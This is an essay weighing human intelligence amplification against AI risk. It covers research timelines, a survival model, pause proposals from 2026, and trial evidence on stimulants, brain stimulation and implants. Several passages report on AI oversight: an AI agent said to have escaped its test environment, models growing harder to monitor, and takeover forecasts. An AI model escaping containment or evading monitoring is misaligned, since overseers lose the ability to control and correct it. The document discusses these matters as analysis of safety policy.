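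Many amplified people would probably join AI companies, but that alone wouldn't make the balance worse. If they chose careers in the same proportions as clever people do now, both sides would grow by the same factor, as in the example where all research doubles. The balance would get worse only if companies attracted a larger share of amplified people than of clever people today, or got more out of each one.

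Companies may also be able to use only so much extra talent. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the effort itself or the means of dividing, coordinating and combining the work. One of its examples is software that coordinates teams of AI agents, which lets a project use more computing power productively. When such means are scarce, adding clever people achieves little. If agents take over more of the work of building AI, human thinking will make up a smaller share of capabilities research, and amplification will speed up that research less. The same would be true of alignment research if agents took that over.

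In his first essay, Benson-Tilsen answers the worry about careers, as he does several others, by saying that fixing the problem takes brainpower too. But as with the treaty, timing matters, because amplified people would have to redirect talent before those who had joined AI companies built dangerous AI. Part of the remedy needs no new ideas, because funders already know how to pay alignment researchers more.

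### Why alignment might make less use of extra brainpower

Benson-Tilsen's most detailed argument is that capabilities research turns extra brainpower into progress more efficiently than alignment research does. Capabilities researchers can always see what current systems fail at, try a fix and find out whether it worked. He thinks most of the important alignment problems will appear only in real AGI, so researchers can learn little about them from present experiments.

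Ideas also combine differently in capabilities and alignment research. A new training method works with many existing designs and datasets, so one advance makes several others possible. In alignment, researchers often advance by learning that some kind of solution cannot work. He compares this to P versus NP, the unsolved question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Mathematicians have proved that whole families of arguments cannot settle it, and anyone who hasn't understood those results will probably waste time on an approach that cannot work. New alignment researchers therefore need to learn what came before, and can't simply divide up the work. He isn't sure that the history of P versus NP quite fits the comparison.

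Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in 2013 against the hope that faster economic growth would help by bringing amplification sooner. *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* argues that growth would bring unsafe AI sooner as well. Less alignment research might get done before amplification arrived, and less time might remain afterwards. Growth would also produce more geniuses, but many of them would work on unsafe AI, which is probably easier to divide among many people than work on safe AI. *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a response to his argument, gives his other reason for pessimism, that unsafe AI gains more from raw computing power.

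Nate Soares illustrates the problem with invented numbers in *A note about differential technological development*. In his example, alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that many people work on at once, but the other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, a project that brings it two years closer is fatal because it leaves too little time for the 25-year pieces, even if it also completes the other 900 person-years of research.

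Soares was arguing against alignment researchers who advance capabilities along the way, and his example only partly applies to amplification. Adding people cannot shorten a 25-year piece of work, but making people smarter might. If the work is 90% thinking and amplified researchers think three times as fast, it takes 10 years. But Soares suspects that fields sometimes have to wait for a new generation who grew up with better concepts, and amplification cannot make a generation grow up faster.

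The difficulty of dividing up alignment work is therefore an argument mainly against weak amplification. Benson-Tilsen similarly thinks alignment gains most from adding extremely smart people, while capabilities research also benefits from adding a larger number of somewhat smart ones. A commenter on Soares's post likewise thought that building AGI might take little more than scaling and tweaking what already exists, whereas alignment could need smarter humans.

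This is a problem for Benson-Tilsen's assumption that everyone should have access to amplification. Wide access to a method with modest effects would produce many somewhat smart people and few extreme ones, the mixture he thinks favours capabilities. Wide access to a strong method would produce both groups.

Another commenter disputed that alignment is so hard to divide up, arguing that engineering is easy to divide among many people, as the speed of technological progress in wartime suggests. A defender of the post replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody has worked out how to solve it even in principle. Once somebody has, many engineers could work on the details at once. Readers who think alignment is already ordinary engineering can dismiss this objection to amplification, but they also have less reason to think geniuses are needed.

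Alignment may also depend more on patience, humility and the habit of looking for flaws in one's own ideas. Benson-Tilsen thinks IQ predicts these traits less well than it predicts technical skill. If both are true, amplification that makes people "more capable but not wiser" would speed up alignment less than the formula implies.

He also raises the possibility that alignment can never finish first on speed alone, no matter how much smarter the researchers become. This would be true if the plan for ending the danger is to build an aligned AI powerful enough to prevent anyone from building an unaligned one. That would require nearly all the knowledge needed to build an unaligned AI, plus the knowledge of how to align it. People would have to know how to build dangerous AI and choose to wait. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by asking for a halt before amplified researchers begin, so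 the important question for their version is how amplification would affect the halt.

### Regulation and persuasion

Benson-Tilsen doubts that amplification would do much to bring about a halt. Advocates already know how to explain the danger, but explaining it takes many hours. Politicians need time to absorb the idea, they have other things to worry about, and opponents lobby them. If amplification works through genes chosen for future children, almost no one now in office will ever benefit from it.

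Meanwhile, the people regulators have to watch would be getting smarter. He fears a threshold beyond which researchers can evade the rules, as some people evade taxes and pirate films. Tax authorities can still fund the state despite a good deal of evasion. On his premises, one successful evasion of a ban on AGI could leave regulators no second chance, so they would need a far better record than tax collectors.

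According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world has time to prepare. If regulators set limits based on how fast today's researchers work and researchers then became faster, superintelligence would arrive before 2040 unless regulators also tightened the limits.

Benson-Tilsen replies in the first essay that nobody knows how to persuade almost everyone to refrain from building AGI for 100 years, so regulation also depends on new ideas. This seems right about keeping a treaty but less convincing about signing one, which takes meetings, votes and bargaining. Nobody has worked out how to keep a treaty for a century, which means detecting hidden research on ordinary computers and holding governments to their promises through wars and changes of leadership. Amplification could therefore undermine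 a treaty if it arrived before the signing, though it would strengthen the treaty if it arrived later. That is a reason to put the halt first, as Yudkowsky and Soares do.

Benson-Tilsen also argues that widely available amplification would help the majority keep reckless people in check. Most people don't want anyone to build dangerous AI, and a method open to everyone would make both them and the people they want to restrain more capable. Restricted access would let a minority escape control. But even an open method would have few users at first, so for some years the situation would resemble restricted access.

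### Would amplified people be harder to govern?

Benson-Tilsen worries that societies would be worse at raising, persuading and punishing people far outside the usual range of ability than they are with ordinary people. Teachers might fail to pass on their values, and officials might not notice when amplified people were lying or badly mistaken. An amplified person could also become overconfident from always being the smartest person present. Members of an early cohort might form a close community and make the same mistakes together, which would add to the danger of concentrating power in a few people.

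The first users might also be unusually willing to ignore warnings. A government that defied international pressure against amplification might also defy rules on AI. Parents who amplified their children despite widespread doubts might raise them to be just as confident in new technology, or enlist them in the parents' own causes. If people persecuted amplified children, some of those children might grow up caring less about everyone else.

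These effects would depend heavily on how a society introduced the technology. If amplification were legal, safe and common, its users would be much like other parents. But if a society disapproved of it, the first people to try it would be less cautious, so the disapproval could cause the recklessness that the society feared. Benson-Tilsen drew up his list partly to learn how to carry out amplification well, and here it gives practical guidance.

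Bitter arguments over amplification could also distract governments from AI. Countries that quarrel about altering children's genes may find it harder to agree on a treaty about datacentres. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) accepts that augmented people might help against an AI that escapes human control, but warns that augmentation may also create new opportunities for misuse.

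### Would rivals race harder?

Some of the harm could come before anyone became smarter. Benson-Tilsen suggests AI developers might hurry if they feared amplified people would replace them as leaders of the field or find ways to stop them. A government might likewise push harder for AGI if a rival had amplification and refused to share it.

This argument is stronger because people can react to news of a promising method immediately, long before any child it helps to produce has grown up. In the invented example, if the news made capabilities research 1.25 times as fast from the start, dangerous AI would arrive in year 16, while the first amplified children were still at school. The treaty would still come in time, but four years before dangerous AI instead of eight.

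Benson-Tilsen's argument about abundance implies the opposite, because the prospect of many more human geniuses could make AGI less tempting. Both reactions could happen at once. Patients and voters might decide they can wait for human geniuses, while company founders decide they cannot. Since founders and their investors set the pace of AI development, their reaction would probably matter more at first, unless voters got governments to act.

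Sharing the method would remove much of a rival government's reason to hurry, which is another argument for open access. It would do less to reassure developers who fear being overtaken, since more people would be able to overtake them. But AI companies already race against one another, so the added pressure might be small, and it would depend on the method. A company that expects to build AGI within five years has little reason to worry about enhanced children who will start work in the 2040s. It would have more reason to hurry if an implant could make its competitors' researchers much smarter next year.

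## Whether amplified people could arrive in time to matter

The most common objection to amplification is that it will come too late. It would take years to develop a method, years for the method to make someone smarter, and years for that person to solve the problem.

### How long each route takes

An existing drug could reach researchers within months, but drugs offer small gains at best. Nobody can put a date on an implant that makes healthy people much smarter. Reprogenetics can't help until the enhanced children grow up, which Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* estimates would take 15 to 20 years or more. A commenter on his *New cause area* thinks an enhanced child would need 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. Neither figure includes the time needed to develop a strong reprogenetic method, which nobody has yet.

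Adult methods would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but Benson-Tilsen expects them to take decades too. Geneticists can compare the genes and abilities of people already alive, whereas testing a new brain treatment on a volunteer takes a year and yields one data point. Animals cannot replace human volunteers because nobody has a good measure of animal intelligence that carries over to humans. Adult brains are also much less flexible than children's. For implants, he thinks each tenfold increase in the number of electrodes could take several years, and strong amplification might need several such increases. He says he would probably leave reprogenetics for adult methods if someone started a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

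### What forecasters expected in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked at the AI company Anthropic from August to October 2026 with access to internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

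Days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the AI Futures Project's forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because of METR's report. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028. In August, the most bullish of them had put the chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029 at 50%.

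Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting. He also reports that alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. If any of these forecasters is roughly right, a child conceived today would still be a child when the important decisions were made.

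Benson-Tilsen accepts that reprogenetics is almost totally useless if AGI arrives within 15 years, but he argues that nobody should be more than about 80% sure that it will. He thinks current AI systems got most of their abilities by copying what people had already worked out, and that they remain well behind people at learning from few examples and inventing good concepts. He also expects AI to do little for the most important research, because writing code has never been what limits it.

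METR's findings weaken this last argument but don't refute it. METR measured progress with an index of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress on those tasks could double while the search for new ideas sped up much less. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had concluded AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

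The copying argument is weaker. A commenter on the *FAQ* pointed out that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, can produce skills that the people who set the tasks lack. The commenter also expects AI systems around 2031 to be able to learn to build their own successors, but slowly, because each round of learning means training a new model. These systems might take many years to find a way to improve quickly. Such a slow takeoff would give the slower routes to amplification a better chance of arriving in time.

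### A simple model of survival

Benson-Tilsen's other reply is that arriving late is worth something even if AGI will probably come first. Suppose there is a fixed yearly risk h that someone builds AGI and everyone dies, and that this lasts until year T, when amplified people find a way out. To get the chance of surviving until then, divide each year into n short intervals. The chance of surviving one interval is 1 − h/n, and the chance of surviving all nT of them is (1 − h/n)^(nT). As the intervals get shorter, this approaches

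survival = exp(−hT)

An earlier way out therefore raises the chance of survival by exp(−h × new T) − exp(−h × old T). The table shows the gain when the way out comes in year 40 instead of year 50.

| Yearly risk h | Survival, way out in year 50 | Survival, way out in year 40 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.7% | 67.0% | 6.4 |
| 2% | 36.8% | 44.9% | 8.1 |
| 5% | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3 |
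| 10% | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| 20% | 0.005% | 0.03% | 0.03 |

The gain is largest at a yearly risk of about 2.2%. At lower risks humanity would probably survive until year 50 anyway, and at higher ones it would probably not reach year 40. At 5%, half of all the risk falls within the first 14 years, yet the gain is still about 5 percentage points, which is Benson-Tilsen's best argument against people who dismiss amplification because they expect AGI soon.

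The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year, that the programme doesn't change it, and that the way out will certainly work and permanently end the danger. It also assumes that nobody finds another way out first.

A constant risk fits badly with the forecasts for 2027, which put much of the danger in the next few years. If humanity instead has a 50% chance of getting through the next five years and then faces a risk of 2% a year, ending the risk in year 40 rather than year 50 adds 4.5 percentage points to the chance of survival. If the chance of getting through the first five years is only 10%, it adds 0.9. Someone who thinks disaster is likely very soon should therefore expect a smaller gain, but need not treat it as zero.

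A solution in year 40 is also optimistic. In *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), Benson-Tilsen modelled the work in more detail. He assumed that amplified people make no difference for 20 years after someone creates the amplification method, and then complete ten successive research stages averaging two years each. A solution therefore comes about 40 years after the method, so a solution in year 40 would require the method to exist today, and one in year 50 would require it within ten years.

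With a 5% yearly risk, he found that having the method in 10 years instead of 15 reduces the risk by 1.8 percentage points, and having it in 10 instead of 20 reduces it by 3.2. With a 3% yearly risk, the five-year improvement reduces it by 3.1 points. He warned that the figures should be lower if the amplified group might fail or if AGI might turn out not to be fatal, and that it might not be possible to speed up such a plan by five or ten years. He has since called some of the model's background assumptions "rather questionable".

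#### How much extra risk would cancel the gain

The programme could itself raise the yearly risk h, for example by making rivals race harder. If it moves the way out from year 50 to year 40 but raises the yearly risk to h′ from the start, the two effects cancel when 40h′ = 50h. This is a 25% increase in yearly risk, whatever h is.

If the speed-up is smaller, a smaller rise in risk cancels the gain. When the way out moves only from year 60 to year 55, a rise of about 9% in the yearly risk is enough. The gain can survive a larger rise if the extra risk comes late. If it came only in the last ten years before a way out in year 40, when amplified people were already at work, the yearly risk in that decade could double before the gain disappeared. Racing set off by early news of the programme would therefore do more damage than an equal rise in yearly risk that began once the amplified people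 had grown up.

### Why the halt has to come first

On the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that amplification is not a plan for avoiding death in 2028 or 2032, and that it cannot run alongside AI development. They allow that AI tools for biotechnology might speed up the work, but they think even people well beyond Einstein's level could not design a safe superintelligence under the pressure of an arms race.

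The survival formula supports putting the halt first. With a yearly risk of 10% and a way out in year 50, moving the way out to year 40 adds 1.2 percentage points to the chance of survival. An agreement that cut the yearly risk to 2% would add 36 points, even if amplification came no sooner. At 2% risk, moving the way out to year 40 would add 8.1 points, so a halt makes amplification more valuable as well as allowing more time for it.

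Benson-Tilsen agrees that a pause is a top priority, but argues that a pause without progress towards a lasting solution is like bailing out a leaking boat without patching the hull. If humanity has only one long-term way out, bringing it forward by a year is worth as much as making the pause last a year longer. This is a fair argument for starting work on both a pause and a lasting solution now, though a pause would also give every other possible solution more time, including some that nobody has thought of yet.

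He adds that amplification is neglected, and asks whether a newcomer would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th on AI regulation or the 3rd on speeding up amplification. If each funder separately decides that amplification comes second, it will receive almost no money. That is a reason to spend something on it, but neglect does not make amplification any faster. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, from the research organisation Forethought, discusses a long-timelines scenario in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2045. If an amplification method took ten years to develop, a child born through it in 2036 would be nine by then.

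### Letting AI do the alignment research

The rival plan is to have AI systems do the alignment research instead of amplified people, so it has almost no lead time. The commenter who raised the 20-to-25-year delay proposed building a safe, aligned AI first, then using it to develop amplification faster and more safely.

AI companies still rely on people. Anthropic's researchers told METR that their work advances mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very weak evidence. The estimates cover AI research in general, so they do not measure how much AI speeds up alignment work.

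Yudkowsky and Soares object to relying on AI for alignment because a system capable enough to help would already be dangerous, and people couldn't check its answers. Their objection also applies to training, since people have no stock of correct answers with which to train an AI at alignment. If AI helps most where answers are easy to check, as METR's index suggests it might, it will speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. Critics of amplification worry about the same imbalance, but AI could cause it decades earlier than amplification would.

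OpenAI acknowledged in November 2026 that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. People can still check parts of an AI's solution by repeating its experiments, having a computer verify its proofs, and testing its monitoring tools on models with planted flaws. But they would also have to judge whether the parts together would produce a safe superintelligence.

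The plan also needs a period in which AI is good enough to help with alignment but not good enough to take over. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) proposes creating one through government action. In its scenario, as summarised by ITmedia, the United States and China agree in 2029 to pause developing new models. From 2030, an international consortium keeps AI at about the level of top human experts. Researchers spend 2035 to 2039 perfecting ways to train honest AI and verify that it is safe, and from 2040 each generation of AI helps to check the next. Lifland and colleagues think that without such a plan, companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher.

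### The proposals of 2026 for a slower pace

*AI 2040* describes a delay of ten years from 2030, the date its creators expected without government action. That might be enough time to amplify adults, if somebody found a method soon. It is too short for reprogenetics, since a child born in 2027 would be 13 in 2040. The delay may also be hard to achieve. Semafor's *View* compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed.

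AI companies have proposed much shorter delays. In July, 1,134 of their employees signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. According to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, Altman also told the UN Security Council that developers should not train AI systems without a strong case that people would stay in control of them.

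In his second essay on the subject, published in November, Amodei asks for legislation and suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next. Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from its test environment. Delays of weeks or months may be long enough to test a model or repair its security, but they make no difference to an amplification programme that needs decades.

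OpenAI's proposal of 30 November differs in tying the limits on AI to human ability. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as confidence in safety methods increases and "as human capabilities grow". Before passing each capability threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. At the first threshold, the test would be whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI suggests measuring AI progress with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations.

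OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers might agree to limit how much frontier AI improves each year. That limit would apply however clever people became, whereas under the new rule, successful amplification could become a reason to allow more powerful AI.

OpenAI does not mention amplification, and "human capabilities" could also mean what people can do with better AI tools. But if the term included amplified people, stronger AI would use up some of the safety margin they provided. That would be acceptable if control depends only on the gap between people and machines, but dangerous if no human, however clever, can control AI above some level.

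Human ability would also rise far more slowly than a company's confidence in its safety methods, the other condition for loosening the limits. Reprogenetics could not raise the ability of working adults for at least 20 years, while a company could become more confident within months. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

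## What trials of drugs, brain stimulation and implants have achieved

Drugs and brain stimulation are the only forms of amplification that AI researchers could start using this year, so the objection that amplification will come too late does not apply to these two. Scientists have tested both on healthy adults for decades. In a typical trial, people in their twenties take one pill or wear electrodes for twenty minutes and then do short laboratory tasks. The gains are small or absent. Implants have achieved far more, but for people who had lost the ability to move or speak.

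### Drugs in healthy adults

People who take prescription drugs to think better mostly use one of three. Doctors prescribe modafinil for narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep in the daytime, and methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. American doctors prescribe dextroamphetamine for both. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies that compared one of these drugs with a placebo in healthy, rested adults.

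Because the studies used many different tests, Roberts and colleagues converted each result into a standardised mean difference, which is the average score on the drug minus the average score on the placebo, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. Modafinil had an effect of 0.12 and methylphenidate 0.21, while dextroamphetamine had no detectable effect. An effect of 0.21 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

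Methylphenidate mainly improved recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42) and inhibitory control (0.27), the ability to suppress an automatic response. Modafinil improved the updating of working memory (0.28), which people use to hold and rearrange information for a few seconds.

Although one SD is 15 IQ points, the effects of 0.12 and 0.21 SD can't be read as gains of about 2 and 3 IQ points. The tests measure attention, recall and self-control one at a time, whereas an IQ score combines many abilities, including reasoning. A drug that keeps someone alert through a dull task might not improve their score on a reasoning test.

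When a study tried several doses, Roberts and colleagues used the highest, and when it tested people at several times, they used the one closest to the drug's peak in the blood. These choices probably favoured the drugs, but the effects were still small. The analysis used only the first day of any longer course, so the results don't show what months of use would do.

Other reviews give similar figures. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019) puts modafinil's effect at 0.10 across 19 trials, with no significant difference between 100 and 200 milligrams, so a bigger dose is unlikely to bring a bigger gain. A third review, *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory*, covers 48 studies of amphetamine and methylphenidate with 1,409 participants. The largest effect it found was 0.45, on memory after a delay. It also found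 signs of publication bias, which inflates the average because studies with positive results are more likely to be published. It concluded that the overall benefit is modest and suggested that healthy people may take stimulants more for energy and motivation than for cognition.

Roberts and colleagues describe an earlier review in which modafinil improved wakefulness, memory and executive function more in sleep-deprived people than in rested ones. An alignment researcher working through the night might therefore benefit, though mostly by regaining abilities reduced by lack of sleep.

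### Exams and harder problems

Short laboratory tests are very different from research, but two recent experiments used more realistic tasks. *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* (Sambeth, Toth and Blokland, 2025) describes one in which 75 students studied four short texts and took an exam on them the next day. Some students took 20 milligrams of methylphenidate before studying, some took it before the exam, and the rest took only placebos. Neither the students nor the experimenters knew who had received the drug. The average scores, out of 72, were 39.4 for those who took it before studying, 40.9 for those who took it before the exam, and 37.8 for the placebo group, but the differences were not statistically significant.

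The paper's title is too strong for this result. Students who took the drug before the exam scored about 0.36 SD above the placebo group, which is more than the average effect in the meta-analyses. With about 25 students in each group, the experiment could rule out a dramatic benefit but not a small one, and it could not distinguish a gain of 0.36 SD from luck. Detecting a true effect of 0.2 SD four times out of five would take roughly 390 students per group.

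Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, used a task that demands more thought, the knapsack problem, in which people choose from items with different weights and values to pack the most valuable load within a weight limit. The number of possible combinations grows so fast with the number of items that a systematic method works much better than trial and error. Forty adults each took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo in separate sessions at least a week apart. After each treatment, they attempted eight problems twice each, with up to four minutes per attempt.

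Participants worked harder after taking the drugs, spending about 29 seconds longer on each problem with methylphenidate and 19 seconds longer with dextroamphetamine. With either drug, they also moved items in or out of the knapsack six or seven more times. Modafinil's effects were smaller and could have been due to chance. Despite the extra work, participants found the best solution about half the time, with no significant difference between drugs and placebo, and the average value of their knapsacks fell slightly.

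Bowman and colleagues measured the quality of effort as the average gain in value per move. The drugs reduced it by as much as a 1.5-step increase in difficulty would, on a scale from 0 to 4. People normally begin by packing the items with the most value for their weight, then adjust. On the drugs, their first full knapsack was more random and had less in common with the best solution.

Participants whose moves were better than average on the placebo also tended to be worse than average on each of the drugs, and vice versa. Luck alone would not produce this reversal, because someone who did well on the placebo by luck should fall back towards the average on another day, not below it. But the estimates come from a statistical model fitted to data from 40 people who took one fairly high dose of each drug, so other researchers need to repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result.

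If this result holds up, it weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's case, which depends on making the best thinkers better. A drug that makes people more persistent and less systematic might help someone who struggles to start work but make an excellent mathematician worse. The experiment also raises a problem for the meta-analyses, because most of the studies behind their averages of 0.12 and 0.21 used standard laboratory tests of attention, memory and planning. Participants in this experiment took tests of that kind too, and neither their scores nor the drugs' effects on those scores predicted how the drugs would affect them on the knapsack problem.

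### Electric currents, magnetic pulses and ultrasound

Brain stimulation has more settings to vary than drugs do, and researchers are still unsure which matter. The most popular method, transcranial direct current stimulation, passes a weak constant current between electrodes on the scalp, usually for 5 to 30 minutes. In *Towards optimized methodological parameters for maximizing the behavioral effects*, Santander, Leslie and colleagues (2024) collected 721 results from 106 reports on healthy young adults, covering movement, visual search, working memory, vigilance and self-control. They tested whether ten features of the experiments, including the strength, duration and location of the current, predicted better performance. Results varied enormously, and most of the features gave no consistent advantage.

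A stronger current does not reliably produce a stronger effect. Santander and colleagues cite experiments on motor neurons in which a current of 1 milliampere had the opposite effect to one of 2 milliamperes, and in which the effect of a steady current reversed after the first 13 minutes. Such reversals make it hard to achieve strong amplification by increasing the current or its duration.

A second method uses an alternating current to push groups of neurons into a particular rhythm. *A meta-analysis showing improved cognitive performance in healthy young adults* (Lee, Lee and Kang, 2023) combined 56 studies with 1,797 participants. Stimulation improved accuracy and similar measures by 0.16 SD but did not make people significantly faster. The best results, about 0.39 SD, came from stimulating the front of the brain at 4 to 7 cycles per second while people did the task. But picking the best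 subgroup after the fact tends to exaggerate the effect, and there were signs of publication bias here too. In 41 of the 56 studies, the researchers did not report whether the experimenters knew who was receiving real stimulation.

These studies come closest to giving results that can be converted into IQ points, because a few of them tested fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, which is a large part of what IQ tests measure. But the four that most clearly tested it had only 18 to 28 participants each. The overall figure of 0.16 mostly reflects memory, attention and perception, so it would be wrong to call it a gain of 2.4 IQ points.

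Random noise stimulation varies the current unpredictably. *Effects of Transcranial Random Noise Stimulation On Cognitive Functions in Healthy Adults* (2026), a meta-analysis of 13 trials with 403 participants, found an average effect of 0.17, with a range of uncertainty from −0.06 to 0.40, so the method may have no effect. Stimulation during the task had a larger average effect (0.37) than stimulation before it (0.00), but the difference could be due to chance. Leaving out one small trial raised the overall average to 0.24 and made it statistically significant.

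*Functional connectivity and GABAergic signaling modulate the enhancement effect of neurostimulation* (Zacharopoulos, Dehghani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same kind of noise improves learning. For five days, 72 young adults practised unfamiliar arithmetic while receiving stimulation at the front of the brain, stimulation further back, or a sham that felt similar. The group stimulated at the front answered the calculation problems about half a second faster than the sham group. The benefit went mainly to people who had weaker connections between the front and back of the brain beforehand, and such people normally learn this kind of arithmetic more slowly. Weaker performers also gained most in the knapsack experiment. In both cases, amplification would narrow the gap between people without producing anyone better than today's best.

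Temporal interference, a newer method, sends two fast currents of slightly different frequencies through the head, so that neurons deep in the brain respond to the slow beat between them. *Modulation of cognitive and motor functions by temporal interference stimulation* reports an average effect on cognitive tasks of 0.29, with a range from 0.10 to 0.48. That is the largest average of any method here, but the analysis includes only 19 outcomes, about half of them tests of movement. Early averages in this field often shrink as larger trials come in.

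Magnetic stimulation, delivered through a coil held against the head, is an established treatment for depression, but the evidence in healthy people is less encouraging. Xu, Nikolin and colleagues (2024) gave a long series of rapid magnetic pulses to two brain regions and found no effect on executive functions, the abilities people use to plan and control their thinking (*Prolonged intermittent theta burst stimulation targeting the left prefrontal cortex and cerebellum*).

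Focused ultrasound can stimulate deeper and smaller areas of the brain than magnets or scalp electrodes can. In 2014, Wynn Legon and colleagues aimed it at the part of the cortex that processes touch, and volunteers became better at telling whether one pin or two were pressing on their skin. So ultrasound can sharpen a sense, but we can infer little from this experiment about whether it could improve reasoning.

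| Method | Studies combined | Average effect in SD | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | Effect varies between tasks |
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 | More effort, possibly of lower quality |
| Dextroamphetamine | 10 | None detected | Few studies |
| Alternating current (accuracy) | 50 | 0.16 | Publication bias |
| Random noise | 13 | 0.17 | Could be zero |
| Temporal interference (cognitive tasks) | Part of 19 outcomes | 0.29 | Very few data |

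In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen suggests that magnetic stimulation and ultrasound might remove inhibitions or break people out of unhelpful states of mind. But he argues that stimulation probably wouldn't raise the cap on what people can work out, because they sometimes reach their best thinking without it. If he is right, stimulation might give a researcher good days more often, which would help with problems that steady work can solve but not with problems that are beyond the researcher even on the best day.

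### Training working memory

Unlike the drug trials, research on mental training has often used reasoning tests that resemble IQ tests. The usual exercise is the n-back task, in which people watch a series of items and say whether each one matches the item a given number of places earlier. In 2015, Jacky Au and colleagues combined 20 studies and found that this training improved fluid intelligence by 0.24 SD. Because the tests resemble IQ tests, it is fair to express this gain as between 3 and 4 IQ points.

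In many of these studies, the control group did nothing between the two tests. People who have spent weeks on a demanding exercise expect to do better afterwards and may try harder. In 2016, Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme examined 145 comparisons from 87 publications, separating control groups that did nothing from those that did another activity. Trained people improved at tasks similar to the ones they had practised, but they showed no convincing improvement in reasoning compared with people who had done another activity.

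### What implants can do

Electrodes inside the skull pick up much clearer signals than electrodes on the scalp. Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded in 2016, uses a device with 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads. Its first participant, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, received the implant in January 2024. Most of the threads slipped out of place within weeks, but the company adjusted its software, and he went on to control a computer cursor at 8 bits per second.

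A bit is the amount of information in one yes-or-no choice. To measure cursor control, researchers ask people to click on targets in a grid and use the formula

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) / seconds

where N is the number of targets. With 1,000 targets, each correct click is worth about 10 bits, so a rate of 8 bits per second means one correct click every 1.25 seconds. That was a record for a brain implant, but Neuralink's own engineers could still do better with an ordinary mouse.

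University groups have made the most progress with speech. In 2023, Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford decoded the attempted speech of a woman with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. Their system produced 62 words per minute, compared with about 150 in normal speech, and got about one word in four wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. In 2024, Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, used 256 electrodes to decode the speech of a man with the same disease. Their system got 97.5% of words right at about 32 words per minute, and he used it to talk with family and friends.

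These results are remarkable for people who had lost their speech, but they do not show that engineers are close to making a healthy person smarter. In these patients, the part of the brain that plans speech still works, and the implant bypasses damage between the brain and the muscles. Engineers also know the right output, because they can ask the patient to try to say a given sentence and train the software to link the brain activity to those words. Neither advantage carries over to reasoning. If a mathematician cannot find a proof, the brain contains no signal for that proof to decode, and engineers cannot train software on a correct thought that no one has had.

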